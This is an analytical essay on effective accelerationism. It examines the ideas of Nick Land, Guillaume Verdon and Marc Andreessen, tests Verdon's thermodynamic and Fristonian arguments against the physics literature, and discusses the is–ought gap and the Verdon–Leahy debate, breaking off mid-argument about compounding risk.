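# Effective accelerationism: do thermodynamics and techno-capital justify speeding up AI?

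## The case for acceleration: Land, Verdon and Andreessen

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement of technologists who want to speed up technological progress, especially in AI, and who believe the laws of physics support their case. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, started it in 2022 with a handful of other Twitter users. He posted as Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, from an account he had opened while working at Google. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he announced e/acc that May, and several readers replied to ask what it was.

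The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of them fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and some want to slow it down, while Verdon and his allies want to speed it up. In a December 2023 interview with Verdon (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), the podcaster Lex Fridman read out four goals from one of the accelerationists' posts: harness more energy, at first through nuclear fission; grow the population and the economy; build artificial general intelligence; and spread to other planets and stars.

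Verdon now runs Extropic, a start-up that designs computing hardware for AI, so he has a commercial stake in the future he advocates. His public persona is also more strident than he is. In a mid-2026 interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that he had deliberately taken the position furthest from prevailing opinion on AI safety to create a second pole in the debate. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to the argument. The essays and long interviews are better, but they assume some knowledge of physics.

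### Entropy, free energy and the Kardashev scale

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same to an observer. Milk in a cup of coffee can be arranged in vastly more ways when it is spread through the whole cup than when it sits in one corner, which is why stirring mixes the two and never separates them. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy does not fall in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A living thing is not isolated. It keeps its own entropy low by taking in food or sunlight and giving off heat and waste, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much as its own falls.

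Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. At constant temperature and volume it is

F = U − TS,

where U is the system's internal energy, T its absolute temperature and S its entropy. The most work the system can deliver is the drop in F. The air in a warm room holds a good deal of energy, but none of it will drive an engine if everything around is equally warm, whereas a charged battery can run a phone. (The neuroscientist Karl Friston, on whom Verdon also draws, uses "free energy" for a statistical quantity that is not a store of usable energy.)

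The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use. Verdon explained its milestones to Fridman as follows: a Type I civilisation commands as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, Type II the whole output of the Sun, and Type III something like the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned these types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is about 13.3; subtract 6, divide by 10, and K comes to about 0.73.

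The figure makes the remaining distance look short. Each whole step on the scale is a ten-billionfold increase in power, and even the last quarter-step to K = 1, which Sagan's formula puts at 10¹⁶ watts, means using 500 times as much as today. At 2% growth a year that would take a little over three centuries. (Sunlight on the Earth comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so Verdon's Type I lies slightly higher, at about 1.12.)

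### Land: capital as an artificial intelligence

The accelerationist half of the name goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s wrote about capitalism in the style of science fiction. His central claim is that capital is an artificial intelligence. Firms put their profits back into production, competition drives them to buy better machines, and better machines widen the market and bring in more profit to invest. Nobody directs this loop, but it discards what fails, keeps what works and gets better at doing both, which is a good part of what people mean by intelligence. People supply it with labour, wants and inventions, so Land sees them as instruments of capital, whereas the ordinary view is that people use markets and machines for their own purposes.

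In "Meltdown" (1994), Land described the world falling into a technocapital singularity. Epoch Magazine explains this as the point where markets, machinery and intelligence are so tightly joined that capitalism works like an autonomous, inhuman circuit. A year earlier, he had called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from "enemy resources", meaning mankind; both phrases appear in Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. The image makes sense without time travel, because if the process ends in a machine intelligence that no longer needs people, the banks, factories and laboratories along the way look in hindsight like stages in its construction. This is a teleology, an account of a process as tending towards an end. Land later coined the word "teleoplexy", the title of a 2014 essay, for a self-reinforcing process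 of this kind.

Land therefore concludes that nobody needs to overthrow capitalism to transform the world. "Capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could," he writes in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). There he rejects the left-wing accelerationism that Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed in 2013, which would keep the technology and drop the capitalism, because he sees the two as one process and the distinction between them as "wholly artificial". He is more guarded about the evidence than his tone suggests, writing that if history has not put the claim beyond question, it has "at least simulated such a vindication".

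The feedback is real, since growth pays for the machines that produce more growth. It is much less clear that this feedback amounts to an intelligence with its own goal, because an avalanche also feeds on itself without having intelligence or a goal.

Verdon adopted Land's central claim almost unchanged. "I'm Landian", he told Hsu, in the sense that he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm. He also took the technocapital singularity and the word "hyperstition", which Land's circle used for a belief that helps to make itself true. But he dropped the enmity in Land's account, in which an alien intelligence feeds on mankind. Verdon describes markets as the means by which people, firms and perhaps one day machines align their interests, and he hopes for a symbiosis. He also added a foundation in thermodynamics and a call to help the process along,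 neither of which Land's account of capital needs.

### Verdon's argument, step by step

In July 2022 Verdon and an anonymous co-founder, who posts as bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It is a page of bullet points, quickly put together by its own admission, and it remains the fullest written statement of the argument. In order, the steps are these:

1. Matter that is out of equilibrium, with energy flowing through it, rearranges itself so as to draw energy from its surroundings and to preserve and copy its own organisation. The physicist Jeremy England's name for this is dissipative adaptation, and Verdon takes it to explain how life began.
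2. It follows that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.
3. More copies of an organism burn more free energy, so living things replicate. Evolution by natural selection is a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is this adaptation on a shorter timescale. An animal that recognises useful patterns can gather more resources within its own lifetime, without waiting for its species to evolve.
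5. People combine into firms and states, or "meta-organisms", which compete for resources. Under capitalism the resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence" too.
6. Such a system adapts best when its variance is high, that is, when many people are trying many different things. Control from the top reduces variance and so slows adaptation.
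7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe". They should lean into the tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations and hasten its limit, the technocapital singularity.

Step 6 has a theorem behind it. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In the simplest version, where each type grows at its own constant rate w and w̄ is the average,

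dw̄/dt = Var(w).

If two equally large groups of firms grow at 2% and 6% a year, their average growth rate starts at 4% and rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, because the faster group's share increases. If all the firms grew at 4%, the average would not change. Selection also reduces the variance in growth rates, so the average stops rising once the faster group has taken over. This is why Verdon wants a constant supply of new experiments and not merely competition among existing firms.

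The other steps vary widely in how well they are supported. The first two present a hypothesis in physics as a settled result, and step 5 extends it to economies by analogy, with no derivation. In step 2, matter converts free energy "to more entropy". By step 7, the argument has attributed a will to the universe, and civilisations convert free energy "to utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, measured in joules per kelvin, whereas utility means what is useful or worth having, and Verdon and bayeslord never define it. The substitution matters because few readers would make sacrifices to increase entropy.

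*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* never plainly states that the process is good, but Verdon did when he spoke to Fridman. He said that adaptation based on thermodynamics produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". He called this the core thesis and said everything else was a question of how.

It seems odd to urge people to do what physics will bring about anyway, and Verdon has three answers to this objection. He told Fridman that the tendency is statistical and concerns the spread of possible futures, so setbacks can happen. He also appeals to hyperstition, since people who expect decline stop building, which makes decline more likely. His third answer, which he gave to Hsu, is harsher. He said that nobody has the power to stop progress and that people can only choose whether to take part, "accelerate or die". This last argument is about prudence. It gives a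 person or a country a reason to keep up with the competition, and that reason would hold even if the competition were a disaster for everyone in it.

### From energy to persistence

Verdon's account of what people should maximise has changed. In 2022 the measure was free energy captured and turned into entropy, or into utility. By December 2023 he was presenting energy to Fridman as an objective "loss function" for civilisation, borrowing the engineering term for the quantity used to score a system during training. He argued that money would not work because currencies change in value, whereas physical energy is objective and "cannot be gamed". This makes the Kardashev scale a measure of progress, and the post that Fridman read out accordingly tells humanity to climb the "Kardashev gradient". Energy use is measurable, but it is doubtful that nobody can game it, since a gigawatt used to heat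 an empty hall raises a civilisation's Kardashev rating as much as one used to run a hospital.

In the 2026 interview, Verdon puts more emphasis on persistence. "I'm just trying to maximize the coherence time of civilization," he told Hsu. The phrase comes from his old field, where a quantum system's coherence time is how long it keeps its state before outside noise destroys it. A civilisation's coherence time is how long it holds together. Verdon now treats energy largely as a means to persistence. He argues that any lifelike system has to capture free energy to maintain itself, so whatever maximises its persistence will also gather free energy.

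This is a change of emphasis more than of doctrine. In the same conversation Verdon calls free energy capture the better metric of progress, describes the climb up the Kardashev scale as "our destiny", and advises a worried young engineer to find the work that would do most to move civilisation up it. Towards the end he offers another candidate, intelligence, which he calls the "ultimate good" and calculates as the power a civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt.

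These standards can diverge. Extropic, Verdon's own company, aims for 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If it succeeded and the world went on using the same amount of power, there would be 10,000 times as much of the ultimate good, but K would still be 0.73. Persistence and energy use can diverge too. A wildfire releases an enormous amount of free energy and is over in days, while a dormant seed uses almost none and can last for centuries. Verdon thinks the measures converge over the long run, because surroundings keep changing and only a system that grows smarter and commands more energy will survive. That is an empirical claim, and he relies on Friston to support it.

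His shift to persistence also gives him a sharper argument against the ethics he attributes to effective altruists. He takes them to be hedonistic utilitarians, though he admitted to Hsu that he did not know whether all of them are. Hedonistic utilitarians want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, measured in units he calls hedons. He objects partly to the measurement, because he says suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics. His more interesting objection is about what pleasure and pain are for.

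Verdon argues that pain signals a drop in an organism's chances of persisting, and pleasure signals a rise. On his account, a burn hurts because fire can kill, and the end of a love affair hurts because it lowers the odds of passing on one's genes or ideas. But these signals are "biased and noisy" estimates, so people who maximise pleasure will find ways to increase it without improving their chances of persisting. He says slot machines and endless short videos do this. The extreme case is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, which feels good for a while but, he told Fridman, leads to decay and death. He concludes that people should aim for persistence itself.

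The warning about bad proxies is fair, and many utilitarians also worry about wireheading. But the analogy with the gauge works only if persistence was what mattered all along. A hedonist can accept the evolutionary explanation of why pain exists and still hold that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that a long life is worth little to a creature that suffers throughout it.

### Andreessen: the machine that serves us

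Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, brought these ideas to a much larger public, with very little of the physics. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, is a long series of short declarations, most of which begin "We believe". Andreessen writes that technology and markets combine to form "the techno-capital machine", a term he credits to Land. The list of "patron saints" at the end starts with Beff Jezos and includes bayeslord and Land.

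Andreessen nevertheless explains the machine in economic terms. Specialisation and trade increase output. Prices fall, leaving buyers with money to spend on new wants, which are endless, and entrepreneurs hire workers and buy machines to meet them. Of the three sources of growth he recognises, only technology can continue for ever, because population is levelling off or shrinking and natural resources run into limits. Technology's two main inputs are intelligence and energy, and he wants each to increase the supply of the other without end. He wants everyone to reach the energy consumption of the rich countries first, and then the whole world to have a thousand times more. On Sagan's formula, a thousandfold rise from today's total would take K from 0.73 to 1.03, so Andreessen's programme, like Verdon's, leads to a Type I civilisation.

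Andreessen gives different reasons for acceleration. He writes that the techno-capital machine "is not anti-human" and that "It serves us." As evidence, he says that the number of jobs, wages and living standards were all at record levels in 2019. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the economic value they create, while the rest goes to society. He argues that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so delaying it means more people will die, and he calls those preventable deaths "a form of murder".

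Such evidence can be checked, and much of it is strong as history, but it is weaker as a guarantee. The Nordhaus figure is an average over past innovations, so a particular new one may turn out differently. Andreessen also holds that comparative advantage secures high employment "regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. Both sides can therefore gain from trade, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on.

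Andreessen's credit to Land is somewhat ironic, because in Land's story capital uses people, while in Andreessen's people are "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Suppose that over the next century the machine economy grows a thousandfold while most people become poorer. Land would have described the process correctly, since he never promised that it would be good for anybody. Verdon would have to call it progress so long as civilisation captured more energy and held together, because he thinks the process is good by virtue of following the direction that physics gives to matter. Andreessen could not call it progress, because he defends the machine on the ground that it serves people, and it would have stopped doing so.

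## Does the physics show a direction towards more intelligence?

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The claim is based on Perunov, Marsland and England's *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), a theoretical paper about how matter changes when an outside force keeps feeding it energy. The paper's mathematics is sound, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than Verdon's and does not involve intelligence.

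### From Crooks's relation to England's equation

The derivation starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Take a system in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature T, which physicists call a heat bath. Suppose the system moves along some path from one arrangement to another and gives off heat Q on the way. Then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT),

where P(reverse) is the probability of the same path run backwards, like a film in reverse, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The bath gains entropy Q/T, so the relation ties the entropy a process produces to how hard the process is to undo. A path that gives off 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. At room temperature 10 kT is only 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and everyday events give off vastly more. This is why a book that slides to a halt on a table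 never draws the heat back out of the wood and sets off again.

Crooks's relation compares a path with its own reverse. Verdon needs a comparison between two different futures, and Perunov and colleagues supply one. They take a starting state I and two possible outcomes, II and III, write a version of the relation for each, and divide one by the other. After some approximations they reach their equation 8, which in slightly simplified notation is

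ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

The left side is positive if II is the likelier outcome. Each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III, and the symbols stand for the following:

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. Its logarithm is the outcome's internal entropy, so other things being equal a disordered outcome is likelier.
- R is the probability of getting back to I from the outcome when the velocities and the outside force are reversed. It is odd at first that a high R makes an outcome likelier, but a low barrier eases travel in both directions.
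- Ψ is the average heat given off on the way to the outcome, in units of kT.
- Φ corrects for fluctuations in that heat. If the heat follows a bell curve, Φ is half its variance in the same units, so heat given off reliably counts for more than heat given off erratically.

The case for e/acc depends on ΔΨ. Suppose II and III differ only in that the paths to II give off 5 kT more heat. Then II is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as III, so the word "exponentially" is justified.

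But suppose the return from II is also less likely than the return from III by a factor of e¹⁰. The log-odds are now 5 − 10 = −5, so III is 148 times as likely as II even though it dissipates less. Such cases are plausible because the terms are linked. By Crooks's relation, a process that gives off more heat is harder to reverse relative to its forward rate, so a rise in Ψ often brings a fall in R. If the two cancel, the extra heat makes no difference to where the system ends up. We need R to tell which case applies. Calculating it takes complete knowledge of the system's transition rates, as Perunov and colleagues admit, and anyone with that knowledge could simulate the system instead.

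The paper's own worked example shows how much the comparison depends on holding the other terms fixed. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, with a barrier 10 kT high on either side. An outside drive makes the left-hand state and its barrier rise and fall together. At its lowest, the left barrier is half its usual height. The particle is then 148 times as likely to hop left as right, and a hop to the left gives off 5 kT of heat, exactly as ΔΨ predicts. The prediction holds because the state and its barrier move together, which keeps the two return probabilities equal. The paper calls this arrangement a contrivance. It also points out that much of the heat in a driven system can come from "futile cycles", in which the system returns to its starting state, so a system can use a great deal of energy without ending up in a new state.

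### What dissipative adaptation predicts

England hypothesizes that the dissipation terms will still often matter in large driven systems. Pushing a swing in the right rhythm gives it far more energy than pushing at random, and some arrangements of matter likewise respond strongly to a particular drive. They absorb work from it, cross barriers that random jostling would rarely carry them over, and then lose the energy as heat, which makes the reverse change unlikely. Over time, the matter should drift into arrangements that look tuned to the drive.

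The account given by Perunov and colleagues does not require living things. They suggest sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes as test cases, and expect it to coincide with natural selection when the matter copies itself. Because it applies equally to all of these, it does not single out minds. Verdon brings in intelligence separately, arguing that a clever animal can gather more energy within its lifetime. That is true of some animals in some places, but it is a biological claim and needs biological evidence. Bacteria have captured energy successfully for more than three billion years without evolving brains.

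The early evidence for England's mechanism was encouraging. His group simulated a chemical mixture and found that the frequency of the drive determined the frequency at which the mixture came to resonate. It also cited an experiment in which silver nanorods assembling under coloured light came to match the light's frequency. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, still calls the idea somewhat controversial because its link to actual physical systems is unclear. Marsh also reports a simulation by Kachman, Owen and England in which the final states absorbed less work than the states before them.

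England had allowed for this in a 2015 article, "Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly", where he wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A glass that resonates with a singer's note absorbs a lot of energy, shatters, and from then on absorbs very little. Its past dissipation explains the shards but doesn't imply that dissipation will continue. England concluded more generally that one cannot assume dissipation rates will always increase. He added that, close to equilibrium, his account agrees with Ilya Prigogine's older principle that a system settles into the state where it produces the least entropy. This is a serious difficulty for e/acc, whose argument depends on energy capture continuing to rise.

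The derivation of Equation 8 assumes a heat bath and an external drive. The Earth has both, since sunlight drives it and cold space takes its heat. The Moon has both too, and it turns a larger share of its sunlight into heat because it reflects less, yet it is lifeless. The universe as a whole has neither, as far as anyone knows, because nothing outside it can drive it or take its heat. Equation 8 therefore cannot support a claim about which outcomes are more likely for the universe as a whole. Verdon could limit the claim to driven regions within the universe, which is where life is found anyway. But whether such a region produces life, and whether that life becomes intelligent, would then depend on the chemistry and history that determine Ω and R there.

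### Friston's free energy is not fuel

For his more recent standard, persistence, Verdon leans on Friston's free energy principle. Friston treats a living thing as if it carried a statistical model of its surroundings. It receives observations o, such as signals from the eyes, and has to estimate their hidden causes s. If q(s) is its estimate and p stands for probabilities under its model, the variational free energy is

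F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

E_q is an average weighted by the estimate. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate is from the best one available given the observations. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, which sets out this derivation, gives the example of seeing an elephant in an office. The KL term is never negative, so F is always at least as large as the surprise.

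If the model gives an observation a probability of one in a thousand, the surprise is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. F is then 6.9 if the estimate of the cause is perfect, and 8.9 if the estimate has a divergence of 2. The calculation doesn't involve physical energy, so F isn't measured in joules. An animal can lower F by correcting its estimate or by making its observations less surprising, for example by moving out of the cold. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* describes variational free energy as just a mathematical construct, and treats homeostasis, the ability to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a range, as the biological part of the theory.

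Verdon connects this to energy by arguing, as he did to Hsu, that whatever maximises a system's persistence will also gather thermodynamic free energy. Some published work does link variational and thermodynamic free energy. *Knowing one's place* (Friston and others, 2015) shows that, in its formulation, variational free energy becomes thermodynamic free energy once the system has minimised it. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives a related link for a population of neurons, but notes that Friston's early writings often conflate the two.

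This link does not support e/acc, because Friston's systems minimise free energy, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to capture more of it. A system that minimises its thermodynamic free energy runs down like a battery, and an organism that runs down completely is dead. In the 2025 derivation, the KL divergence corresponds to the free energy that the system loses as heat while it relaxes towards equilibrium.

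A better argument for Verdon starts from the fact that prediction takes energy, as when a brain tracks its surroundings. *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024) distinguishes the two free energies and uses the trade-offs between them to explain why organisms from plants to predators have such different metabolic strategies. So persistence requires some energy, though the success of plants suggests that a low-energy strategy can work very well.

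The principle is also too general to distinguish growing systems from stable ones. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, apply it to organelles, cells, organisms, societies and anything else that is bounded and organises itself. A village that has used the same amount of energy for centuries satisfies it as well as an expanding city does, so the principle cannot be evidence that growing systems last longer. Proponents usually treat it as mathematics, and say that only the specific models people build with it can fail a test.

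Verdon has announced papers with some of Friston's collaborators. One of them, Maxwell Ramstead, interviewed him for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pushing compute to the limits of physics* (2025). No joint paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the argument that persistence leads to ever greater energy capture still rests on Verdon's interviews.

### Maximum entropy production and the energy record

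The best recent support for a thermodynamic trend towards more intelligence comes from physicists at the University of Illinois with no evident connection to e/acc. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) defends a proposed law that a system away from equilibrium takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. If the law held generally, it would give Verdon's argument much of the support that England's equation does not.

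They tested it with silver particles suspended in alcohol between two electrodes, under a fixed voltage, with a resistor to limit the current. At first the suspension hardly conducted. Then the electric field drew the particles into a chain that bridged the electrodes, the current jumped, and the circuit as a whole gave off more heat. In 21 runs in which silver flakes formed a chain, the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum the circuit could carry. When they connected two samples side by side, usually only one formed a chain, because the first chain lowered the voltage across both samples.

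A strength of the experiment is that Han and colleagues calculated the maximum entropy production in advance. Otherwise, any outcome could be called the maximum that the constraints allowed. But this maximum is not hard to approach. At a fixed voltage, total entropy production is proportional to the current, so anything that lowers the sample's resistance increases both. Once the chain's resistance has fallen to about 3% of the resistor's, the circuit is at 97% of its maximum, whatever made the chain grow. In some samples, the particles sank to the bottom before a chain formed, and the experimenters accept that the proposed law is probabilistic and heavily debated.

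They then move from the silver chains to civilisations, proposing that maximum entropy production drives the ascent of the Kardashev scale, an ascent they call "not optional or cultural". This is an analogy with no derivation, and the reasoning is again circular, because nobody can calculate a civilisation's maximum in advance and they say themselves that the constraints can keep widening. Their forecast comes from fitting an exponential curve to about two centuries of energy use, with growth of 1.5% a year. The curve reaches Type I around the year 2600 and Type II around 4100. Both dates fall outside the ranges given in the text, which are 200 to 500 years from now for Type I and a further 3,000 to 10,000 years for Type II.

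The energy record also does not establish that growth is exponential. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) analysed world energy production from 1965 to 2024, when it rose from about 5 to 20 trillion watts. Exponential growth of 2.01% a year fits the 60 annual figures very well, but so does a straight line rising by 0.244 trillion watts a year, and a standard statistical comparison does not distinguish between them.

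The exponential puts Sagan's Type I about three centuries away, while the straight line puts it about 41,000 years away. The comparison rules out the steady 1% annual growth that Kardashev assumed in 1964, but it does not determine the shape of the curve. It therefore does not support Gurovich's occasional description of the observed growth as slower than exponential.

Physics does set a limit to growth on Earth, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If a civilisation released 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear fuel on the ground, it would add about 8% to the heat the planet absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm it by roughly 5°C before any feedbacks. The same science can be used to argue for both sides. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), for example, calls the growth of complex systems a physical imperative, then argues that the Earth's capacity to shed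 heat will limit it. A civilisation could avoid this limit by moving its industry into space, as Verdon hopes, but whether it does so will depend on costs and decisions that thermodynamics doesn't determine.

### Two black holes

If entropy is the measure, as it was in the 2022 *Notes*, then life hardly registers on the largest scale. A black hole of mass M that does not rotate has entropy

S = 4πGM²k / (ħc),

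where G is the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For one solar mass this comes to about 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k. Because the entropy grows with the square of the mass, a merger increases it. Two holes of 3 solar masses have 9 times that entropy each, or 18 times together, while a single hole of 6 solar masses has 36 times. The merger therefore adds about 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k. This assumes that no mass is lost. In a real merger about 5% of the mass escapes as gravitational waves and the new hole spins, which reduces the gain to about 1.1 × 10⁷⁸ k.

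A civilisation that used 10³⁷ watts, roughly the light output of the Milky Way, and radiated all of it as heat at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background, would produce about 2.7 × 10⁵⁹ k of entropy every second (P/T). It would need about 220 billion years to match the one merger on the simple figure and 130 billion on the realistic one, or 9 to 16 times the present age of the universe. These assumptions overstate the civilisation's entropy production, since its radiators would have to be warmer than the background to lose any heat, and warmer radiators produce less entropy per joule.

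So anyone who wanted to maximise entropy would merge black holes and would have little reason to care whether civilisation survived. Verdon could answer that he counts only the entropy that organised matter produces from the free energy it captures. But he would then be favouring organised matter for some reason other than the second law, which applies to entropy from any source.

The example is not an objection to the version of e/acc that maximises persistence. If a civilisation kept the two black holes apart because their merger would threaten its planets, it would forgo more entropy than it could produce in a hundred billion years, and by Verdon's newer standard it would be right to do so. But if Verdon relies on that standard, he can no longer use entropy production to explain why the future should hold larger and smarter civilisations. He has to show by other means that the systems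 that last are the ones that keep growing.

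## Does a direction in nature tell us what is good?

Suppose Verdon found the missing evidence, and physicists agreed that the systems that last are the ones that capture more and more energy. That fact about what happens would not by itself give anyone a reason to want it to happen.

Verdon thinks physics supplies the reason too. He told Hsu that e/acc is a framework "built from the ground up" from physics to describe what is good and moral. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, he says physicists can turn nihilistic because nothing seems to have a point if the universe is heading for heat death, with no free energy left. He says that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence pulled him out of this nihilism, but the comfort he found in nature's direction doesn't show that the direction is right.

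### The missing premise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morals moved from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how they got from one to the other. Purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, which philosophers call the is–ought gap. For example, "This bridge will collapse under a lorry" does not entail that nobody should drive a lorry across it, unless we add that people should not make bridges collapse.

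Verdon's argument needs an addition of the same kind:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends towards larger and smarter civilisations.
2. People ought to help along whatever matter tends towards.
3. So people ought to help build larger and smarter civilisations.

Line 2 is a value premise, so no experiment on driven matter could establish it. It is also hard to believe as it stands. In a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that her nitrogen and phosphorus should return to the soil. Verdon could answer that cancer destroys organised matter, whereas the tendency he has in mind builds it. But he would then need a standard for choosing among nature's tendencies.

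He used a narrower premise with Fridman, that the process which produced us is good and should continue. But the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was part of that process, and nobody wants another impact. A third possible premise is that the survival of civilisation is good. Nearly everyone accepts that to some degree, but people accepted it long before Crooks published his relation and would still accept it if England's hypothesis turned out to be false. The more plausible the value premise is, the less the physics adds to the argument.

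In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued against defining "good" as a natural property. His argument would apply to Verdon if he tried to do without a separate premise by defining "good" as whatever persists. One of Moore's targets was Herbert Spencer, who he thought had confused "more evolved" with "better". Whatever natural property is proposed, we can know that a civilisation has it and still sensibly ask whether the civilisation is good. If "good" meant having that property, the question would be as empty as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

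Moore's test is not decisive. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was, and perhaps goodness will likewise turn out to be persistence. But chemists had evidence, since water being H₂O explains how it boils, freezes and reacts. A theory of goodness should similarly fit the cases we are surest of, and persistence does not always fit them. One example is the nightmare Verdon described to Hsu, in which a world government has a monopoly on AI and manipulates the population into consenting to anything. He said he would "rather die" than let it happen. He argued that such a regime would stagnate until an asteroid wiped it out, but he also called it "no way to live", and that objection would apply however long the regime lasted.

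Biologists argued about this in the nineteenth century. T. H. Huxley, a combative defender of Darwin, discussed it in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that evolution produced both cruelty and kindness, so we cannot use it to justify preferring one to the other. As he put it, "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Huxley also warned that "fittest" only means best suited to the conditions, though it sounds like "best". If the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that moral progress depends on combating what he called the cosmic process, not imitating it.

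The usual objection to Huxley is that people are part of nature, so their resistance is as natural as what they resist. He accepted this, and it is a bigger problem for e/acc than for him. If everything people do is part of nature, a government that bans large AI models follows the laws of physics just as much as a company that trains them, so "follow nature" gives no reason to prefer either.

### The debate with Connor Leahy

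Verdon had to answer objections like these in person in February 2024, when he debated Connor Leahy on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). The episode, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), runs nearly three hours. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026. The Modern CTO Podcast introduces him as US Director at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI.

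It began with about a quarter of an hour on whether any technology should be banned, and Verdon eventually conceded that some might have to be. Then they turned to leaded petrol. From the 1920s refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and the exhaust damaged children's brains. Neither refiners nor drivers paid for the damage, so the market gave them little reason to stop. Governments banned the fuel one by one, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

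The next case was a hypothetical about what people should do if somebody discovered how to make empty space collapse. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if it isn't, a disturbance could in principle start a collapse that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Verdon countered with the possibility of dangerous aliens, against whom a civilisation that had grown faster would presumably fare better.

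The central exchange was about growth. Leahy said he valued other things, such as happiness, friendship and puppies. Verdon asked why Leahy liked friendship, then answered that evolution had built the liking into people. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing "is" with "ought", a charge he made repeatedly. Some listeners thought it unfair, because Verdon had only explained where a value came from.

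They were right about that one remark. An explanation of why people like friendship contains no "ought", so it cannot contain the error. Verdon would make the error if he went on to infer that friendship matters only so far as it serves growth. But he needs some such step, because without it growth is just one of many things a person might care about.

A little over an hour in, Leahy asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet should be open to everyone, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. He explained afterwards that he asks conditional questions like these because arguing about whether an AI is dangerous is only worthwhile with someone who would not publish it if it were.

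Verdon's position was unclear. Sometimes he spoke as though "good" meant growth. At other times he defended a much milder view, that growth matters a great deal, institutions need improving, and it is too early to restrict AI. He once conceded that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. His critics thought he retreated to the milder view under pressure and returned to the stronger one when it eased. The milder view is easier to defend, but it does not depend on thermodynamics.

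Leahy's own case concerns ruin. He said that AI was only the most pressing example, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. A civilisation that keeps inventing more powerful technologies without getting better at handling them will, he argued, eventually invent one it cannot survive. If each major invention carries a chance p of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving n of them is

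(1 − p)ⁿ.

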